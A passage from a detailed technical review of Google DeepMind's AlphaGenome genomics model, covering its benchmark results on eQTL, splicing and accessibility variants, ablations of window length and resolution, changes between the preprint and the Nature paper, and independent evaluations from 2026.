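| Differences in gene expression between cell types | Borzoi | 14.7% |
| Total PRO-cap signal | ProCapNet, a PRO-cap specialist | 15% |
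| Shape of the ATAC-seq signal | ChromBPNet, an accessibility specialist | 1.6% |
| Shape of the DNase-seq signal | ChromBPNet | 9.5% |

One of the two losses was by only 0.3%.

Other models predict different tracks at different resolutions, so the developers adapted AlphaGenome to each comparison. For Enformer, they trained a version on Enformer's training intervals, with an extra head for Enformer's tracks. For Orca, they resized AlphaGenome's contact maps to 4 kb bins. They compared AlphaGenome with ChromBPNet only where both had trained on the same experiment. This left four cell lines for DNase-seq and only one for ATAC-seq, so the 1.6% lead on ATAC-seq is based on that one line.

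AlphaGenome had no close competitor that predicts read counts for splice junctions. The correlation between its predicted counts and the measured ones, on a log scale, was 0.76 in brain cortex and 0.75 in both lung and whole blood. These figures cover only junctions with at least one measured read, so they don't count errors where AlphaGenome predicts a junction that the cell never makes. A separate test counts those errors by checking how well the model tells real junctions from false ones. Avsec and colleagues acknowledge that the model is still imprecise about sites that a cell uses only part of the time, and about differences in splicing between tissues.

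### Predicting the effects of eQTLs

The Nature paper's main result for mutations is that AlphaGenome matched or beat the best outside model on 25 of 26 tests. The developers chose the tests, and the count gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one. For example, AlphaGenome scored 0.629 and Borzoi 0.621 on variants that change where an RNA molecule ends. The absolute scores are more informative than the count, and the eQTL results are among the clearest.

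People inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants near a gene correlate with its expression even if only one affects it. The developers used GTEx variants with at least a 90% probability of being the cause, as estimated by a statistical method called SuSiE. The test chromosomes contained 6,208 of these variants, which formed 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue.

| Task | Measure | Borzoi | AlphaGenome |
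|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | Rank correlation | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Direction (up or down) | AUC | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Telling causal eQTLs from other variants, after extra training | AUC | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The improvement in effect size is about 26% by the formula above, and the improvement in direction is about 20%. (The paper's text attributes a 25.5% gain to "sign prediction", but that figure fits the effect-size scores.)

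The effect-size score mostly measures how well a model predicts the direction of a variant's effect. Over all 17,675 combinations, AlphaGenome's rank correlation is 0.50. When Avsec and colleagues ignored the signs and compared only the magnitudes, it fell to 0.10. If half the variants raised expression, a model that got every sign right but assigned the magnitudes at random would still have a correlation of about 0.75. AlphaGenome is therefore much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers expression than at predicting by how much.

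Predictions with high scores are more reliable. Among eQTLs that scored beyond about the 99th percentile of common variants, the correlation was 0.73 for AlphaGenome and 0.61 for Borzoi. When the cut-off was set so that 90% of the predicted directions were right, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the eQTLs and Borzoi covered 19%. This is a large practical gain, but more than half of the known eQTLs still lack a confident prediction.

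Avsec and colleagues also applied the scores to genome-wide association studies, which link variants to diseases and other traits. Such a study usually narrows a signal to a "credible set" of variants, one of which is probably the cause. For 18,537 credible sets, the developers tested whether AlphaGenome could predict if the trait-increasing version of a variant raises or lowers the expression of the most likely target gene. With a cut-off that gives 80% accuracy on eQTLs, the model predicted the direction for at least one variant in 49% of the sets.

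That figure is generous because the sets contain about 31 variants on average, which gives each set many chances to pass, and the cut-off is a raw score of only 0.015, a 1.5% change in expression. When the developers weighted each variant by its probability of being the cause, the share fell to 11%. The standard method, which checks whether an eQTL and a trait signal probably share a cause, resolved 17%. The two approaches mostly resolved different sets, so they are useful together.

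Telling causal eQTLs from other variants at similar distances from a gene is harder. Without extra training, AlphaGenome had an AUC of 0.68, which Avsec and colleagues describe as comparable with Borzoi. They then trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on AlphaGenome's scores from all modalities. This raised the AUC to 0.75 and worked better than a random forest trained only on the RNA-seq scores. Accessibility and histone marks evidently provide information about causal variants that the expression score alone lacks.

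### Splicing variants and the loss to Pangolin

ClinVar is a public database in which laboratories and clinics classify variants as pathogenic or benign. Avsec and colleagues tested three groups of ClinVar variants. The "deep" group contains variants in introns, away from splice sites, and variants in coding DNA that leave the protein unchanged. The second group contains variants within a few bases of a splice site. The third contains missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein. It includes only those that AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's model for such variants, rates as probably harmless to the protein, so splicing is a plausible reason for any that are pathogenic.

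The score for each test is the area under the precision–recall curve (auPRC), which is high when a model ranks the true cases first. Random guessing gives a score equal to the share of true cases in the data.

| Test | Random guessing | Best other model | AlphaGenome | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinVar, deep | 0.02 | 0.64 (Pangolin) | 0.66 | about 3% |
| ClinVar, near splice sites | 0.13 | 0.55 (Pangolin) | 0.57 | about 5% |
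| ClinVar, missense | 0.05 | 0.16 (Pangolin, DeltaSplice) | 0.18 | about 18% |
| MFASS | 0.04 | 0.54 (Pangolin) | 0.51 | about −6% |

(The improvements and the values for random guessing follow from the rounded scores and the sizes of the full datasets, so they are approximate.)

AlphaGenome leads by 0.02 in all three ClinVar groups. Relative to the other model's score, that lead ranges from 3% to 18%, and the percentage is highest on the test where every model performs worst.

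AlphaGenome clearly scored below another model only on MFASS, a laboratory assay of 27,733 single-letter variants in or next to 2,339 exons. Researchers put each exon into a small artificial gene and measured how often cells included it in the RNA. A variant counts as disruptive if it changes the included share by at least half. Pangolin scored 0.54, AlphaGenome 0.51, and SpliceAI and DeltaSplice both 0.49. The artificial genes lack the DNA that normally lies far from the exon, so AlphaGenome's long input may be of little use here.

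The junction score is the part of the splicing method that earlier models lacked. Used alone, it beat those models on every splicing benchmark except MFASS and the deep ClinVar group. This is good evidence that predicting which splice sites the cell joins is useful beyond predicting the sites.

### Variants that affect accessibility

Some variants correlate with how open the chromatin is around them, just as eQTLs correlate with expression. Avsec and colleagues tested the model on several sets of these variants from the ChromBPNet project, mostly measured in white blood cell lines from people of European or African ancestry. AlphaGenome beat both Borzoi and ChromBPNet at identifying the causal variants and at predicting their effects. Its lead over ChromBPNet in predicting effects averaged 8.0% across five datasets.

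For causal variants in the African-ancestry set, predicted and measured effects on accessibility had a correlation of 0.74, well above the eQTL result. Accessibility is easier to predict because the effect appears at the variant itself and does not depend on a distant gene. As with eQTLs, part of the agreement comes from direction, and the correlation between magnitudes alone was 0.45. For variants that change the binding of one transcription factor, SPI1, the correlation was 0.55 with direction included and 0.12 for magnitudes alone.

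AlphaGenome had a smaller advantage on CAGI5, a benchmark in which laboratories mutated short regulatory sequences and measured the change in a reporter gene's activity. Its DNase-seq scores for the matching cell type correlated with the measurements at 0.57, about the same as ChromBPNet and Borzoi. A regression trained on scores from several modalities and all cell types raised the correlation to 0.65, the best result on the benchmark.

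### TAL1: several modalities, one explanation

The leukaemia mutation that replaces a C with ACG near *TAL1* is one of several known to switch on this gene. Avsec and colleagues scored three groups of these mutations: insertions upstream of the gene, a single-letter change in an intron, and a mutation that creates an enhancer downstream. Laboratory studies had already shown that all of them raise *TAL1* expression.

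The developers compared each real insertion with random ones of the same length, to check that the model was not responding to just any insertion at these places. They compared the single-letter change with the other possible letters at its position. In the blood-forming cells closest to the origin of this cancer, AlphaGenome predicted larger increases in *TAL1* expression for the cancer mutations than for the controls. Across all RNA-seq tracks, the difference was greatest in relevant tissues such as the thymus and blood-forming cells.

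For the ACG mutation, AlphaGenome's predictions across modalities fit together as steps in one mechanism. At the mutation, it predicts more H3K27ac and H3K4me1, which are signs of a new enhancer, and more accessible DNA. Along *TAL1*, it predicts more H3K36me3, a mark of active copying into RNA, which fits the loss of repressive marks near the gene's start and the rise in its RNA. A model of expression alone could have predicted the rise in RNA but not the mechanism behind it. As with *DLG1*, the predictions share a trunk, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

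The developers located the responsible letters by *in silico* mutagenesis, which replaces each base in turn with the three alternatives and scores every change. If the alternatives at one position score −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 for expression, their mean is −0.5, so the original letter gets a contribution of +0.5. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 bp of the site affected the predicted *TAL1* expression. In the mutated sequence, changes to the new MYB motif did, in agreement with earlier experiments. So did changes to a second motif nearby, which resembles motifs recognised by the ETS family of transcription factors. This second motif had no effect without the mutation. Its role is unknown, but a laboratory could test the prediction.

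### What changed between the preprint and the Nature paper

Nature received the manuscript on 16 May 2025, a month before the preprint appeared, and accepted it on 4 December. Many results are the same in both versions, including the eQTL and ClinVar scores quoted here. The main differences are these:

| | Preprint, June 2025 | Nature, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Variant tests matched or won | 24 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
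| Track tests won | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Lead over Borzoi on expression differences between cell types | 17.4% | 14.7% |
| Measure used against ChromBPNet | Total signal | Shape of the signal |
| Lead over ChromBPNet, ATAC-seq | 8% | 1.6% |
| Lead over ChromBPNet, DNase-seq | 19% | 9.5% |
| Activating marks predicted to rise at the *TAL1* mutation | H3K27ac, H3K4me1, H3K4me3 | H3K27ac, H3K4me1 |
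| Comparison of *TAL1* scores across tissues | No | Yes |
| Distillation without random mutations | Not reported | Reported |

The extra win is consistent with a difference between the two versions' summary charts, where one variant result rises from −1.1% to +5.4%. The loss to Pangolin on MFASS appears in both.

AlphaGenome's leads over ChromBPNet are smaller in the Nature paper than in the preprint, but the two use different measures, so the drop does not mean that the model became worse. The preprint compared how well each model predicts the total signal in a region. The Nature paper uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares only how the signal is distributed over the bases and is 0 for identical shapes. A prediction at exactly half the true height everywhere would therefore score a perfect 0. AlphaGenome's lead is larger for the amount of signal than for its shape. For DNase-seq,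 Avsec and colleagues give 9.5% on the new measure in the text, but their summary chart appears to show 6.4%.

The wording also became more cautious. The preprint's section heading "AlphaGenome enables state-of-the-art enhancer-gene linking" became "Competitive enhancer–gene linking" in the Nature paper. The Nature paper also adds the focus on protein-coding genes to its list of limitations. It does not explain these changes, though Nature published a peer review file alongside it.

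## DeepMind's tests of window length, resolution and joint training

AlphaGenome has a longer window and finer output than Borzoi, and the models also differ in training data and distillation, so any of these could explain AlphaGenome's lead. To separate the causes, Avsec and colleagues ran ablations on the first AlphaGenome, retraining it with one part of the design changed: the window length, the resolution of the training targets, the mix of data or the use of distillation.

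DeepMind trained most versions four times from different random starting points, so the spread between runs shows how much scores can differ by chance alone. These were pretrained models, not the distilled student that scores mutations. Avsec and Latysheva list 12 measures, all on human data. Six concern tracks: RNA-seq coverage, differences in gene expression, splice junction ratios, ATAC-seq, histone marks and contact maps. The other six concern variants that affect expression, splicing, accessibility or the place where an RNA ends. The paper plots the scores as curves and describes the patterns in words.

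### Five window lengths

AlphaGenome accepts any input whose length is a multiple of 2,048 bp, so the same network can train at one length and make predictions at another. The developers used five lengths:

| Window | DNA on each side of the centre | 128 bp positions | Contact-map grid | Windows per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kb | 4 kb | 64 | 4 by 4 | 8,192 |
| 32 kb | 16 kb | 256 | 16 by 16 | 2,048 |
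| 131 kb | 66 kb | 1,024 | 64 by 64 | 512 |
| 512 kb | 262 kb | 4,096 | 256 by 256 | 128 |
| 1 Mb | 524 kb | 8,192 | 512 by 512 | 64 |

DeepMind used proportionally larger batches for shorter windows, so each training step covered about 67 million bases at every window length. Without this adjustment, a model trained on 8 kb windows would have processed less than 1% as much DNA per step as one trained on 1 Mb windows, and that difference alone might have explained a low score.

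The experiment combined training and test lengths in three ways:

| Trained on | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mb | 8 kb to 1 Mb | Best at 1 Mb, and progressively worse on shorter inputs |
| 8 kb to 1 Mb | 1 Mb | Models trained on 32 kb or less did worse than those trained on longer windows |
| 8 kb to 1 Mb | The same length as in training | Often no better than the 1 Mb model on the same short inputs |

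Testing the 1 Mb model on shorter inputs keeps its parameters fixed, so any drop in accuracy must come from the input. But a short input both lacks the distant DNA and is unlike anything the model was trained on. In an 8 kb window, attention spreads over 64 positions instead of 8,192, and every base lies within about 4 kb of an edge.

The models tested at their own training length help to separate these explanations. If the 1 Mb model did worse on 32 kb inputs mainly because it was not trained on that length, a model trained on 32 kb windows should clearly beat it on those inputs, and often it did not. Most of the drop is therefore probably due to the missing DNA. However, training on 1 Mb windows may also improve the network's local features, which could hide a penalty for the unfamiliar input length.

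Testing models trained on short windows with 1 Mb of DNA checks whether a long window is needed only when making predictions, not during training. A model trained on 8 kb has only related positions up to 63 apart, but at 1 Mb it has to handle distances of up to 8,191. Its poor results show that supplying more DNA after training is not enough, but they don't show whether the model ignores the distant DNA or whether that DNA disrupts its predictions.

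Avsec and colleagues conclude that training and testing at 1 Mb gave the best results overall. They draw the sharpest contrast with lengths of 32 kb or less, and give no figure for the gain from 512 kb to 1 Mb. That gain is the most relevant to the design, because Borzoi already had a 512 kb window.

### Why a longer window helps

Longer input can improve predictions for reasons other than including more enhancers. In a 200 kb gene, for example, a 32 kb window around the last exon leaves out the promoter. An 8 kb training window can't contain both ends of a 10 kb intron, so the model can't learn which donor and acceptor the cell joins. A contact map for 8 kb has only 16 entries.

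The variant tests have another problem, because AlphaGenome's standard expression score requires the whole gene to be inside the window. If a variant lies 50 kb from a gene, a 32 kb window centred on the variant contains none of the gene, so no model could predict the effect from that window. Avsec and Latysheva don't say how the ablation treated such variants. If it counted them as failures, part of the drop on eQTLs would be due to missing genes rather than missing regulatory DNA.

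By this reasoning, contact maps and gene expression should lose the most from a short window, and accessibility should lose the least because it is a mostly local signal. The paper's text describes the effect of length for all tasks together, without ranking the tasks.

Users can therefore run one model on inputs of several lengths. Someone who needs only local predictions can give the 1 Mb model a 131 kb input, which has an eighth as many bases and a sixty-fourth as many pairs of positions for attention to compare. The predictions are often at least as accurate as those of a model built for that length.

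### Coarser training targets

To test resolution, the developers trained models on targets at 1, 2, 8, 32 and 128 bp. All the models received the same DNA input at single-base resolution and used the same encoder, transformer and decoder. They differed only in their targets, their loss and the point in the decoder where the output heads take their embeddings. The experiment therefore tests the value of single-base output, but cannot show the effect of giving the network coarser DNA input.

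The developers made the coarser targets in different ways:

- For RNA-seq, CAGE, ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, they added up the counts in each bin.
- For splice sites and their usage, they kept the highest value in each bin, so a bin counts as a donor if any of its bases is one.
- For splice junctions, they repeated the coarse embedding across all the bases in its bin and ran the junction head as usual.

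Training on 1 bp targets consistently gave the best results. The benefit was clearest for splice junction ratios (PSI5 and PSI3) and for ATAC-seq, where accuracy generally fell as the bins grew.

An example explains both results. Suppose the ATAC-seq cuts at eight neighbouring bases are 0, 9, 1, 0, 0, 1, 9 and 0, because a bound protein shields the middle. An 8 bp target records only the total of 20, so a model trained on it gets no signal that the cuts fall on either side of the protein.

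For splicing, suppose an exon's donor can join either of two acceptors 4 bp apart, with 36 reads supporting one junction and 4 supporting the other, giving PSI5 values of 0.9 and 0.1. With single-base embeddings, the junction head can predict a higher count for the acceptor with the stronger motif. If both acceptors fall in one 128 bp bin, they share an embedding, and only their distance from the donor distinguishes them.

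Using coarser targets for the other assays hardly affected predictions of histone marks and contact maps. The targets for these two stayed at 128 bp and 2,048 bp throughout, so the change could affect them only through the shared trunk. Evidently the trunk learned the features needed to predict both even without single-base targets for the other assays.

The variant scores were also robust, which is more surprising because the model is meant to assess single-letter changes. Avsec and colleagues point out that these scores often combine predictions over a large region, such as all of a gene's exons. A mutation still changes the input at one exact base, and a model with coarse output can capture its effect in a bin's total, as Enformer did.

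Single-base output is still useful for some mutations, such as one that extends an exon by four letters, but these are rare in a benchmark that averages over thousands of variants. The result suggests that finer output contributed little to AlphaGenome's lead on eQTLs.

A separate comparison with Borzoi supports this reading. The developers trained an extra AlphaGenome head on Borzoi's RNA-seq data at single-base resolution, then repeated each of Borzoi's 32 bp predictions 32 times so they could compare the two models base by base. AlphaGenome's lead was larger for raw coverage than for its logarithm, and it shrank when they averaged coverage over each gene to compare overall RNA levels. Avsec and Latysheva think the extra lead on raw coverage comes from the boundaries between exons and introns, which Borzoi's 32 bp bins blur.

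### Training the trunk on one kind of data

The remaining ablation tests whether AlphaGenome benefits from learning many assays together. Separate models for each kind of data, such as splicing or accessibility, could not all be compared on the same tests. A model trained only on splicing, for example, would have no RNA-seq output, so it could not be scored on the eQTL tests.

The developers got around this with stop-gradients. Training adjusts each head's weights to reduce that head's prediction errors. Normally, gradients from every head also flow back into the trunk, but a stop-gradient blocks them. In the splicing version, only gradients from the splicing heads reach the encoder, transformer and decoder, so the RNA-seq head has to use features the trunk learned from splicing data.

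They trained eight models for each of four groups:

- accessibility: ATAC-seq, DNase-seq and contact maps
- expression: RNA-seq, CAGE and PRO-cap
- splicing: splice sites, site usage and junctions
- histone marks

The full model generally beat all of these, though the benefit varied by task. Training on accessibility data alone was enough to predict variants' effects on accessibility well, but eQTL predictions improved with the full set of data. This makes biological sense, because a variant can change a gene's RNA through its promoter, an enhancer or splicing, and different assays measure these.

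Most heads are single linear layers, so a low score is ambiguous. If a trunk trained on splicing gives poor histone-mark predictions, the features may be absent, or present in a form that a linear layer can't extract. The four groups also exclude transcription factor binding, which has more human tracks than any other modality. Some of the full model's advantage could come from those data.

Avsec and colleagues also trained the model with one group left out, which usually caused only a modest drop in performance. Training on a single group often harmed variant predictions, so combining groups helps, but no one group is indispensable. An active promoter, for example, shows up as open chromatin, H3K27ac and the start of an RNA, so removing one of these signals leaves the others.

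DeepMind also added the data groups one after another. Track predictions improved most when the matching data was added. Variant predictions gained most from the early addition of expression and accessibility data, and less from each later group. The order affects these results, because when two groups carry similar information, the later one looks less useful. Still, the result agrees with the Borzoi experiments, in which accessibility data improved RNA-seq predictions.

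Since contact maps share a group with ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, these results can't show whether learning how DNA folds helps the model connect enhancers to genes. Testing this would require removing only the contact maps.

### Where the 99% figure comes from

The Nature paper's main justification for a 1 Mb window is that 465 of 471 confirmed enhancer–gene pairs fall within 1 Mb. The pairs come from *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, which introduces ENCODE-rE2G, a set of models that predict which enhancers act on which genes. To test the models, it combines results from CRISPR experiments on candidate enhancers in K562 cells, a leukaemia cell line. Of the 10,356 pairs tested, 471 counted as confirmed.

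Avsec and colleagues don't define "within 1 Mb". It most likely means the enhancer lies less than 1 Mb from the gene's TSS, in either direction. *Mapping enhancer–gene regulatory interactions from single-cell data* applies that limit to K562 CRISPR data and has 461 confirmed pairs out of 9,225, which is close to 465.

If so, the 99% overstates what the model can use. A 1 Mb window reaches only 524 kb to each side of its centre, so an enhancer 800 kb from its gene counts among the 465, but a window centred on either one leaves out the other. To fit both, the user would have to centre the window between them, which would leave about 124 kb beyond each if it were centred midway. The paper doesn't give the share of pairs within 524 kb, but it is probably still high, since Enformer's developers estimated that a model reaching 100 kb each way could cover 84% of the pairs they knew of.

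The figure also depends on which distances the experiments covered, because a screen can't confirm a pair it never tests. Some tested pairs were more than 1 Mb apart, since six of them were confirmed. If the two papers started from the same data, the difference between their totals means that at most 1,131 tested pairs, or 11%, were that far apart. Six confirmed pairs out of 1,131 would be only 0.5%, compared with about 5% of the pairs within 1 Mb.

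Confirmed pairs therefore seem to become rare at very long distances, at least in this cell line. But weak effects are harder to detect, so the screens may have missed some distant enhancers. Some confirmed pairs may also be indirect, with the enhancer acting on one gene whose protein then affects another. *Mapping enhancer–gene regulatory interactions from single-cell data* accounts for this in a second CRISPR dataset by weighting each pair by the probability that its effect is direct.

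### Linking enhancers to genes

The same CRISPR data provide a more direct test of long-range prediction. Given a gene and a list of candidate enhancers, the model has to rank the confirmed ones above the rest. The developers had 10,353 enhancer–gene pairs after dropping three whose genes were missing from their annotations. Random guessing would give an area under the precision–recall curve of about 0.045.

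They scored each pair as follows:

1. Centre the input on the midpoint of the gene and predict its RNA-seq coverage in K562 cells.
2. Compute the gradient of the predicted expression with respect to the input. This estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each base, for the whole window at once.
3. Average the size of the gradient over 2,400 bp around the candidate enhancer, giving more weight to the middle. A base 300 bp from the centre counts about 61% as much as one at the centre.
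4. Divide by the average for the whole input, so that genes with high expression don't get high scores for every candidate.

A candidate outside the window gets a score of zero.

AlphaGenome ranked the confirmed enhancers better than Borzoi did, especially those more than 10 kb from the TSS. The longer window explains at most part of this lead. Borzoi's window extends 262 kb to each side, so its score is automatically zero for the most distant candidates, but an enhancer 20 kb away is normally well inside both windows.

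AlphaGenome's result against ENCODE-rE2G is more impressive, because the extended version of ENCODE-rE2G is a logistic regression trained on these same CRISPR results, with many laboratory measurements from K562 cells as inputs. AlphaGenome came within 1% of the extended version's score without any training on enhancer experiments. It clearly beat the simpler version, which relies on DNase-seq, and a baseline that prefers the nearest candidates. Adding AlphaGenome's score to the extended version improved its predictions at every distance, so the sequence evidently provides information that the laboratory measurements lack.

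These results all concern ranking. The score uses the size of the gradient and ignores its direction, and it does not estimate how much a gene's RNA would fall if the enhancer stopped working. Avsec and colleagues report that both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimate the impact of very distant enhancers. They wrote "somewhat underestimate" in the preprint and dropped "somewhat" in the Nature paper. Karollus and colleagues had found the same gap between ranking and effect size in Enformer.

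A ranking test in a single cell line is fairly limited evidence about distant regulation. Summarizing a commentary for *Cell Research* in *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, Murphy (2026) lists rigorous evaluation against experiments on distant DNA among the important remaining gaps.

### eQTLs near and far from the gene

On every eQTL task, which tests predictions for natural variants, AlphaGenome's accuracy falls as the distance between the variant and its gene increases. Beyond 35 kb, it predicts the direction and size of effects better than Borzoi, but Avsec and colleagues call this improvement "mild".

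A variant 50 kb from a TSS is far inside the window, so the window's edge cannot be the main reason for the decline. AlphaGenome's longer window also cannot easily explain its lead at such distances, because Borzoi's window covers them too. AlphaGenome may give distant DNA too little weight. Distant eQTLs may also be harder for any model to predict, because their effects are often small and statistical methods can pick the wrong variant as the cause.

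The developers set a single cut-off on the quantile score at which 90% of the predicted directions were right overall, then checked accuracy in four distance ranges. It was similar in all four, but far fewer of the distant eQTLs passed the cut-off. A strong score is therefore about as trustworthy for a distant variant as for a nearby one. A weak score is little evidence that a distant variant has no effect, because the model misses many that do.

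Distance can also make a model look better than it is. In the dataset Borzoi's developers had used for telling causal eQTLs from other variants, the two groups lay at different distances from the TSS, so distance alone could partly separate them. Avsec and Latysheva sorted the variants into ten distance ranges and randomly discarded non-causal ones until each range held equal numbers of both, so that distance no longer predicted which variants were causal.

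Accuracy can fall with distance even over a few kilobases. On variants that change where an RNA ends, AlphaGenome scored 0.762 and Borzoi 0.727 when the variant was within 50 bp of the site where the RNA is cut. When the test included all variants within 10 kb, both models scored lower, and AlphaGenome's lead shrank from 0.035 to 0.008. All these variants lie within 1% of the window's length from the site, so a longer window would not help.

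## Independent tests in 2026: how much distant DNA the model uses

By late 2026, several groups outside Google DeepMind had tested the first AlphaGenome on data they chose themselves. None of these tests covers AlphaGenome 2, which appeared in November. Most were not designed to measure how much distant DNA the model uses, so the relevance of each result depends largely on where the tested variants lie.

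### A ClinVar test that 10 kb of DNA can win

The GUANinE benchmark compares DNA models on very large sets of examples. In *GUANinE v1.1 reveals complementarity of supervised and genomic language models*, Robson and Ioannidis (2026) added a task in which a model has to separate pathogenic from benign single-letter variants in ClinVar. The test set has about 12,000 variants, nearly half of them pathogenic.

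| Method | DNA it takes in | Score (100 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Sei and Pangolin combined | about 10 kb | 95.13 |
| AlphaGenome (K562 version) | 1.05 Mb | 93.17 |
| Pangolin | about 10 kb | 85.63 |
| CADD v1.7 | not applicable | 84.64 |
| Variant type only | not applicable | 76.74 |
| Sei | 4 kb | 50.85 |

CADD is an established score that combines many annotations of the genome. Sei, which predicts chromatin measurements, and Pangolin, which predicts splicing, together beat AlphaGenome with about 1% of its input. For this winning entry, Robson and Ioannidis used AlphaGenome's scoring method to condense Sei's outputs.

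Robson and Ioannidis link the result to earlier reports that long-input models don't fully use distant sequence. They also suggest that AlphaGenome's advantage on this task comes largely from predicting splicing and chromatin together. The table supports this, since Sei does badly alone but raises Pangolin's score by almost 10 points when the two are combined.

The test reveals little about how models use distant DNA, however, because it consists mainly of benign variants inside introns and pathogenic variants at splice sites. A baseline that uses only the type of variant scores 76.74. A model can usually recognise a broken splice site from the sequence around it, so even perfect use of an enhancer 200 kb away would hardly raise the score. The result shows that models don't need a megabase of sequence for this kind of variant, but it doesn't show how the same models would compare on variants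 in distant enhancers.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of input length, because the three models differ in training data and design. Running AlphaGenome on the same variants with its input cut to 10 kb would have been a cleaner test, similar to DeepMind's own ablations.

AlphaGenome was tested on only this GUANinE task because Google DeepMind had not fully released the model at the time, and the terms of its online service prohibited evaluations of more than a million examples. On another task, about average chromatin accessibility, Sei scored 70.5 with 4 kb of input and Borzoi scored 70.7 with 524 kb. Accessibility is mostly a local property, which helps explain the similar scores. Sei also has nearly 900 million parameters, and Robson and Ioannidis argue that developers with a fixed computing budget must trade input length against model size.

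### Editing the RHD gene

The *RHD* gene determines whether a person's blood is Rh-positive. Mutations in its coding DNA do not fully explain why some people's red cells carry more of its protein than others'. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants underlying RHD expression*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the July 2025 preview of AlphaGenome to look for non-coding variants that reduce the gene's expression, then tested two in the laboratory.

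The researchers edited the DNA of K562 cells, which express *RHD*. AlphaGenome had predicted a large drop in RNA for a change from G to A at position 25,272,434 of chromosome 1, and a small drop for a change from C to T 12 bases away. The researchers measured the gene's RNA and used a fluorescent antibody to detect its protein on the cell surface. The G-to-A edit clearly reduced both, and the C-to-T edit had a weaker effect, matching the predicted order.

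Two edits provide only modest support. The editing enzyme also changed other bases near the G-to-A site, and AlphaGenome had predicted that these changes would lower expression too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a single letter. For the weaker edit, the paper's results section reports a marked fall in RNA, but its discussion describes no meaningful change.

The two sites lie 41 and 29 bp from the start of the transcript, so a model with a 1 kb window could have attempted the same prediction. Liu and colleagues limited their search to the gene and 10 kb on either side, because many of the more distant regulatory marks fell in regions assigned to neighbouring genes. Their experiment tests AlphaGenome's predictions at a promoter, but not its use of distant DNA.

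### Blood eQTLs in three populations

In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) compared AlphaGenome with Borzoi over much longer distances. They used RNA and genotypes from the blood of 224 African American, 209 Caribbean Hispanic and 235 non-Hispanic White people. They ran version 0.5.0 of the AlphaGenome software and one of Borzoi's four copies, and scored both with AlphaGenome's formula for gene expression.

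They examined two sets of eQTLs. The nominal set contains every variant significantly associated with a gene's expression, including many that are associated only because they are inherited along with the causal variant. The fine-mapped set contains variants with an estimated probability of at least 90% of being causal.

Both models did poorly on nominal eQTLs. Within 3 kb of the TSS, AlphaGenome's rank correlation with the measured effects ranged from 0.03 to 0.14 across the three groups. Beyond 35 kb, where 68% of the eQTLs lay, the correlations were near zero for both models. AlphaGenome's correlation rose to 0.75 in the African American group and 0.80 in the White group for fine-mapped variants within 3 kb. The Caribbean Hispanic group had too few such variants to test.

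The models may use distant DNA despite the near-zero correlations beyond 35 kb. The nominal set probably contains many variants with no effect of their own, and these should score near zero. For the fine-mapped variants, agreement between the two models declined much less with distance. Beyond 35 kb in the African American group, the models' scores for these variants correlated at 0.82, compared with 0.05 for nominal eQTLs. The higher figure is based on only 18 variants, and two models with similar designs and training data can agree and both be wrong. Still, it suggests that both models respond to some distant variants.

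Sun and colleagues also tested whether the size of a score separates fine-mapped variants from unlikely candidates at similar distances from a gene:

| Group | Borzoi, AUC | AlphaGenome, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 0.714 | 0.758 |
| Non-Hispanic White | 0.743 | 0.756 |

The two models' 95% confidence intervals overlap in every group, so AlphaGenome's window, twice as long as Borzoi's, gave it no clear advantage. But AlphaGenome predicted the direction of fine-mapped effects better than Borzoi in nearly every group and distance range. Its lead on these data might have been smaller if it had been compared with the average of Borzoi's four copies.

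Sun and colleagues consider more precise fine-mapping the most direct explanation for the higher scores in the African American group. Fine-mapping narrowed each signal in that group to about 22 candidate variants on average, compared with 44 in the White group and 53 in the Caribbean Hispanic group. Causal variants are easier for any model to pick out when the list is more precise, so the higher scores do not mean that the models work better on African American genomes.

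### Predicting differences between people

The Nature paper did not test AlphaGenome on differences in expression between people, where Enformer had often predicted the wrong direction. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, ran this test on GTEx data from 953 people. He chose 300 genes, ranging from unpredictable to highly predictable, and gave AlphaGenome each person's two copies of the megabase around each gene's TSS.

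AlphaGenome's predictions correlated positively with measured expression in 72% of 3,430 combinations of gene and tissue, compared with 45% for Enformer. Its median correlation was 0.07 higher than Enformer's. For the gene *CUTALP* in lung, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome.

The longer window is only one possible reason for this improvement. AlphaGenome had also trained on average expression in the GTEx tissues. Enformer has no outputs for those tissues, so Shen had to fit a regression to its embeddings. Simple statistical models trained on individuals' data still did better than AlphaGenome overall. AlphaGenome significantly beat one of them, a random forest, in only 63 combinations.

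Shen also estimated the effect of every known variant in the megabase around one gene, *ABI3*. The strongest effects lay in a 20 kb region around the TSS. AlphaGenome and the random forest ranked the same variant there as most important, but differed on the others. The random forest was trained on people's measured expression and had no built-in bias toward nearby DNA, so the shared top variant suggests that AlphaGenome's focus on nearby sequence reflects the biology, at least at this gene.

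Li, Luo and Huang (2026), in *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, tested models on data from 100 people in the Geuvadis dataset. AlphaGenome, using its full window, did best among the models not trained on data from individuals, but its correlations were modest. Its predictions of the differences between people passed a loose significance threshold for 64 of 200 genes, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

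Li and colleagues' own method, xDecoder, adds a small network to an existing DNA model and trains it on the genomes and RNA of 50 people. The best version used Caduceus, a DNA language model with a 131 kb input, and passed the same threshold for 99 genes. On this task, training on individuals therefore helped more than an eightfold longer input window did. But it helped only for genes in the training set. For new genes, the correlation stayed close to zero even when they trained on 250 people.

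*A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes* similarly reports that training on personal genomes improved predictions for new people, but mainly because the models identified useful variants at each gene. The models did not learn general rules that link sequence to expression.

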